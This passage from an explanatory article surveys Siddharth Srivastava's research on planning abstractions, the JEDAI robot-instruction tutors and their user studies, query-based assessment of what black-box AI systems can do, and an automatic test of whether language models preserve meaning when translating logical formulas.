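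They then look at what happens when a designer drops a fact from a description, such as which block the robot is holding. In reality, picking up a block and placing it somewhere else always moves it. In the simplified description, the planner cannot tell after the pickup whether the robot has the block, so the placing action may move it or do nothing. As a result, no plan is guaranteed to move any block.

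A faithful abstraction should at least be *Markovian*, meaning that the result of an action depends only on the current abstract state and not on how the agent got there. If [a] is the simplified version of action a, then for every abstract state s and every sequence of k actions,

[a₁ … aₖ](s) = [a₁] … [aₖ](s).

On the left, the robot carries out the whole sequence in the real world, and then we simplify the result. On the right, we simplify after every action. In the example, the left side has one outcome and the right has two.

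Srivastava and colleagues proved that an abstraction is Markovian if it keeps every fact that any action depends on. They also found that an abstraction is not Markovian if and only if the agent can reach a group of real states from which an outcome in the simplified description is impossible. In the example, these are the states in which the robot is holding the block, because placing the block cannot leave it where it was.

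Keeping every relevant fact is safe but often impractical. For example, picking up a can depends on the position of everything near it, which is the detail a designer most wants to leave out. The paper therefore also looks at how to drop such facts without making the description wrong.

One way is to separate uncertainty from choice. Suppose a robot can place a block from the left or the right, and its gripper ends up on the side it used. If the description omits that link, placing a block has two possible outcomes. An ordinary planner has to prepare for both, so it cannot guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left, even though the robot can choose the left. *Angelic nondeterminism*, a concept from earlier work by Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, marks outcomes that the agent can choose, so the planner can find a plan that leaves the gripper on the left.

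Sometimes an action has too many possible outcomes to list. Putting down a jar, for example, may block the way to any of dozens of objects, depending on its exact position. In such cases the description can state only that the action may add obstructions, and a geometric program works out which ones.

A planner can then work with an incomplete description. It proposes a plan, a second program uses a more detailed description to test whether the plan is possible, and any failure becomes a new fact for the next attempt. The 2014 interface worked in much this way, and the 2016 paper places it in a wider family of methods that don't have to involve robots.

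The paper contains proofs and examples but no experiments. It covers only actions with definite outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues start from a detailed description that they assume is accurate, and the designer must decide which facts to drop. They listed a search through possible abstractions as future work.

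## Arizona State University: the AAIR lab, its funding and its tests of AI systems

In his work at Berkeley, Srivastava assumed that someone already had an accurate description of what a robot could do. At Arizona State University, he and his students have worked on ways for a robot's owner, who usually has no such description, to get one.

Srivastava built up his research group, the AAIR Lab, after joining ASU. By 2020, according to the university, the lab was studying how a machine can make long sequences of decisions under uncertainty. In February 2026, Srivastava told The State Press that people will get more out of AI when "users can identify what their AI systems can safely do" and leave the systems to do it. He said this requires research on how to assess AI systems efficiently even as they change. Daniel Bramblett, a doctoral student in the lab, said the group also studies how confident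 users must be before they assign a task.

Undergraduate, master's and doctoral students work in the lab, and the more experienced ones guide newcomers. Much of their work is theoretical, but they also test algorithms on three robots: Alfred, which has an arm on a mobile base; HoShi-R, a Toyota robot designed to assist people; and YuMi, which works at a tabletop. Srivastava said that experiments with real robots often expose assumptions that many existing methods need in order to work at all.

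When DeVos wrote about the lab in 2024, the robot Alfred was learning to clear dishes from a table. The researchers demonstrated how to pick up and put down a cup and a bowl. Their algorithms used these demonstrations to work out reusable actions for moving dishes, and the robot then chose its own route and arm movements. Engineers had programmed robots to set tables before, but had written the basic actions by hand. The article gives no success rates. Srivastava hopes that such robots will take over jobs that are "dirty, dull or dangerous", such as cleaning hospital rooms. He also wants people to be able to give them short instructions safely, so that a robot he asks for coffee does not bring him beans, run into his family or set the house on fire.

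### What the grants paid for

These are the lab's main grants. Arizona State University gives no amounts for the two Navy projects.

| Dates | Funder | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | National Science Foundation, Convergence Accelerator | Robots that teach factory workers to use them | $1 million |
| 2020, for five years | National Science Foundation, CAREER award | Abstraction for settings with unknown objects and events | About $500,000 |
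| May 2021 to April 2024 | Office of Naval Research | Assistants for troubleshooting AI systems on ships | Not listed |
| May 2023 to April 2026 | Office of Naval Research | Training and education for AI systems that adapt | Not listed |

Smaller projects covered robots that work among people (2022–23, with money from an industry consortium) and the reuse of learned knowledge in new tasks (2023–24). ASU's profile of Srivastava lists no award from 2025 or 2026, but it highlights only some of his grants.

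The Convergence Accelerator project was about how to train people to use AI systems whose behavior may change from day to day, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Siddharth Srivastava Awarded NSF Grant on AI and the Future of Work* (2019). Srivastava told ASU Now that a factory cannot replace five workers with five computer science graduates every time it buys a new robot, because there aren't enough graduates. He wanted the robot to do the training. For example, a worker could ask the robot why its arm had not gone straight to an object, and learn one of its limits from the answer that its hand might have hit the table.

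His team of ten included specialists in robot control, tutoring systems and law. One member, Katina Michael, doubted that replacing people with robots would necessarily save money, and warned that companies tend to cut training when they spend more on machines. Srivastava's plan would help workers stay employable but would not stop a factory from cutting jobs if the new robots needed fewer operators.

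With the CAREER award, Srivastava set out to extend his doctoral work to homes and other places where nobody can list every object in advance. He said the right abstractions had let him compute general solutions in his earlier research, and he wanted robots to use the same methods in these settings. The award helped pay for much of the lab's later work, including its methods for assessing black-box systems and its 2025 paper on language models.

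### JEDAI, a program for learning to instruct robots

Both National Science Foundation awards also supported JEDAI, which stands for "JEDAI Explains Decision-Making AI". Shah, Angle and colleagues (*JEDAI*, 2021) designed it for people with no training in AI. The user builds a plan on screen from blocks, each of which stands for a step such as "pick up the plank with the left gripper". If the plan is correct, a task and motion planner converts it into movements for a simulated YuMi or Fetch robot (the lab calls its own Fetch Alfred). If a step's preconditions don't hold, JEDAI explains the problem, covering only one error at a time because several explanations at once might overwhelm a beginner.

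In *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots*, Karia, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested an improved version, JEDAI.Ed, which adapts its exercises to each user. It keeps a score for every action, which rises by one when the user applies the action correctly without a hint and falls by one otherwise. When the program searches for the next exercise, it favors actions with low scores, which are the ones the user finds difficult. Other programs work out what went wrong, and a language model puts the explanations into everyday words.

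The team hired 43 university students without a computer science background and discarded one invalid response. Half of the remaining 42 used JEDAI.Ed and the other half used JEDAI. After three practice tasks, they had 12 minutes to make a robot in a coffee shop deliver several cans, which required at least 16 instructions. The JEDAI.Ed group took 235 seconds, 20% less time than the JEDAI group, although four students using JEDAI.Ed and three using JEDAI could not solve the task.

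Another 19 students used JEDAI.Ed with random practice tasks. They took about as long as the JEDAI group, so the adapted exercises probably account for most of the improvement. In the main study, 95% of JEDAI.Ed users and 71% of JEDAI users said they had become more curious about AI and robots. The statistical tests of such opinions compared each group's answers with a neutral answer, not with the other group's answers.

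The researchers also took JEDAI.Ed to two high schools, where about 90 students tried it and most completed the tasks without supervision. These results from students don't show whether a robot could retrain workers in a factory, as the 2019 project had proposed.

### How to question a black-box system

JEDAI can explain a robot's limits because its designers have already described the robot's actions. *Capability assessment* means using a system's answers or behavior to work out what it can do, under which conditions and with what results. Pulkit Verma studied this for his doctorate under Srivastava.

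*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a method that needs a list of an AI system's instructions, a simulator in which the system can carry them out, and a list of facts that the user understands, such as "the package is at the dock". The method returns the preconditions and effects of each action in terms of those facts. The system doesn't need to be able to use the user's vocabulary.

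Checking every possible description would take far too long. An action may require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because they make a fact true when it already had to be true, or false when it already had to be false. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of fact and action, so even with two actions and five facts, there are 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 282 million.

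The program therefore builds the description one detail at a time:

1. It adds an undecided detail to the description so far, such as whether loading a package removes it from the dock. Each possible setting of that detail gives a candidate description.
2. It looks for a starting state and a sequence of actions that would have different results under two of the candidates.
3. It has the system carry out the sequence in the simulator, and records how many steps the system completes and the final state.
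4. It discards any candidate that the result contradicts, then moves on to another detail.

An ordinary classical planner chooses the question in step 2. The program combines the two candidates into one planning problem. The goal is a state where the candidates disagree about a fact or where only one of them allows the next action. A plan that reaches this goal is a question that can tell the candidates apart.

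For example, suppose a delivery robot can load packages into a truck. Under candidate A, a loaded package is no longer at the dock. Under candidate B, it is in the truck but also still at the dock. The program starts with the truck and package at the dock and has the robot load the package:

| | Steps completed | Package in truck | Package at dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | Yes | No |
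| Candidate B | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Robot in the simulator | 1 | Yes | No |

The program discards B. Because B is only a partial description, this also rules out every complete description that could be made by filling in its undecided details. There are up to three of these if one detail is undecided, nine if two are and 27 if three are. The program can therefore reject a huge number of descriptions without writing them out.

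A failed step is harder to interpret. If the robot can't load the package, the reason may be a fact that neither candidate includes yet. The program then looks for a state where the action works and tests individual facts to see which ones matter.

The user can read the completed description as ordinary statements. In this example, the robot can load a package if the package and the truck are in the same place. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at the dock.

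### How well the questions work

Verma and colleagues tested the program on ten standard problems from the International Planning Competition. For each one, they gave an artificial agent a correct description of its actions and hid that description from the program. They ran the program on ten instances of each problem, with at most 60 random starting states to choose from. It found the correct descriptions with these numbers of questions:

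| Problem | Actions | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Blocks world | 4 | 9 | 48 |
| Logistics | 6 | 18 | 68 |
| Rovers | 9 | 82 | 370 |
| Barman | 17 | 83 | 357 |
| Freecell | 10 | 100 | 535 |

Each question took less than 25 milliseconds on average, except in Freecell, a card game, where it took 2.2 seconds. A program can quickly put a few hundred questions to a simulator, though a person would find it tedious to ask that many.

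The team compared the method with FAMA, an earlier program that learns from recordings of behavior. FAMA sometimes got close to the correct description sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it received more recordings, so a user could not tell when to stop. The researchers gave FAMA random sequences of three actions, whereas their own program chose its questions. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence that well-chosen questions are more useful than random observations.

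Verma and colleagues also proved that their program always finishes and returns only descriptions that are equivalent to the true one. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every action has one definite outcome.
- The program can see the full state.
- The system doesn't change during the questioning.
- The user's facts are sufficient to describe how the system works.
- Each action's preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold.

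The simulator must also be accurate, since its errors can end up in the description. A household robot will often break these assumptions, for example when it drops a cup or can't see into a drawer.

### Systems that change, and actions that may fail

Later work by Verma and his colleagues removed some of these assumptions. Verma's *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* describes DAAISy, a program that reassesses a system after an update. It uses the old description and a few observations to guess what has changed.

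If a robot can't drive directly from a lab to a warehouse under the old description but now makes that trip, it has gained an ability. If the old description includes the direct trip but the robot goes through a factory instead, it may have lost an ability, though this inference works only if the robot always chooses the shortest plan.

DAAISy then asks only about the details that may have changed. In *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, Srivastava and Verma compared it with starting from scratch when half of the description had changed. To reach the same accuracy, DAAISy needed an average of 11.4 questions instead of 40 in the blocks world, and 61 instead of 316 in Rovers.

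A list of basic actions may also tell the user very little. In a video game, the actions might be five keystrokes, but a user wants to know whether the character can fetch a key, open a door or defeat a monster. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) identify such capabilities from recorded changes in the game, then ask the system whether it can get from one state to another. In a user study, one group read descriptions of six capabilities and another read descriptions of the five keystrokes. The first group was faster and more accurate at working out how the character could get from one scene to another.

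*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extends the questioning to actions whose outcomes depend on chance. The resulting description includes probabilities, such as how likely a robot is to pick up a cup or drop it.

Verma's dissertation shared the ICAPS Best Dissertation Award in 2025 with Correa's work on planning without grounding. Srivastava was not on the awards committee that year. The committee said Verma's work "establishes the foundations for a new research area" and praised its proofs of correctness. It also praised the methods for needing less data than other approaches and for letting outsiders assess many kinds of AI system without strong requirements on how developers build those systems.

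### Testing language models without an answer key

The newest papers listed on Srivastava's ASU profile date from 2025. They include the JEDAI.Ed study, work with Rashmeet Nayyar on programs that invent reusable actions as they learn, and a paper with Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati on simplifying explanations for users. Another, which the lab presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), is about testing large language models automatically.

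In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Karia, Bramblett and colleagues measured whether a language model can translate a logical formula into English and back without changing its meaning. This matters when people use models to turn written requirements into computer code, because a small mistake can change what the program does. Fixed tests are unreliable because a model may have seen the questions during training. Judging whether an English translation is correct also takes an expert.

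The lab's method avoids both problems. A program generates a new formula at random, and the language model describes it in English. The researchers then clear the model's context, so it has only the English description when it turns that description back into a formula. A theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

Suppose p means "it is raining today" and q means "it was sunny yesterday". The program generates "p and q and p". The model writes that it was sunny yesterday and is raining today, then translates this back as "p and q". The second formula is shorter but true in exactly the same cases, so the model passes.

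A model could also pass by making two mistakes that cancel out. Karia and colleagues estimate the probability of this as

(1 − a)(1 − b)h,

where a is the probability of a correct translation into English, b is the probability of a correct translation back, and h is the probability that a wrong English description still leads to an equivalent formula. If a and b were 0.8 and h were 0.1, for example, the result would be 0.004, or one case in 250.

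The team tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Phi, on about 85,000 different formulas and text patterns. The models did well on short formulas but got worse as the formulas grew. When a logical formula had more than 20 operators, such as "and", "or" and "not", no model preserved its meaning more than half the time. The exception was a simple class of formulas that the researchers had used to tune their instructions. The models often misplaced parentheses. Two step-by-step reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, also failed to preserve meaning reliably on a smaller set of about 400 examples.

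Models that did well on this test also tended to do well on several established tests of reasoning and translation, with correlations of 0.7 or higher. This suggests the method can give an early indication of a model's ability when no new hand-written test is available. The method has a theoretical limit, because no program can decide for every pair of formulas in first-order logic whether they are equivalent, but the theorem prover ran out of time in only 0.66% of cases.

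Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones in the study, so its scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. But the test can generate new and longer formulas as needed, and researchers can use it on current models without writing a new answer key.
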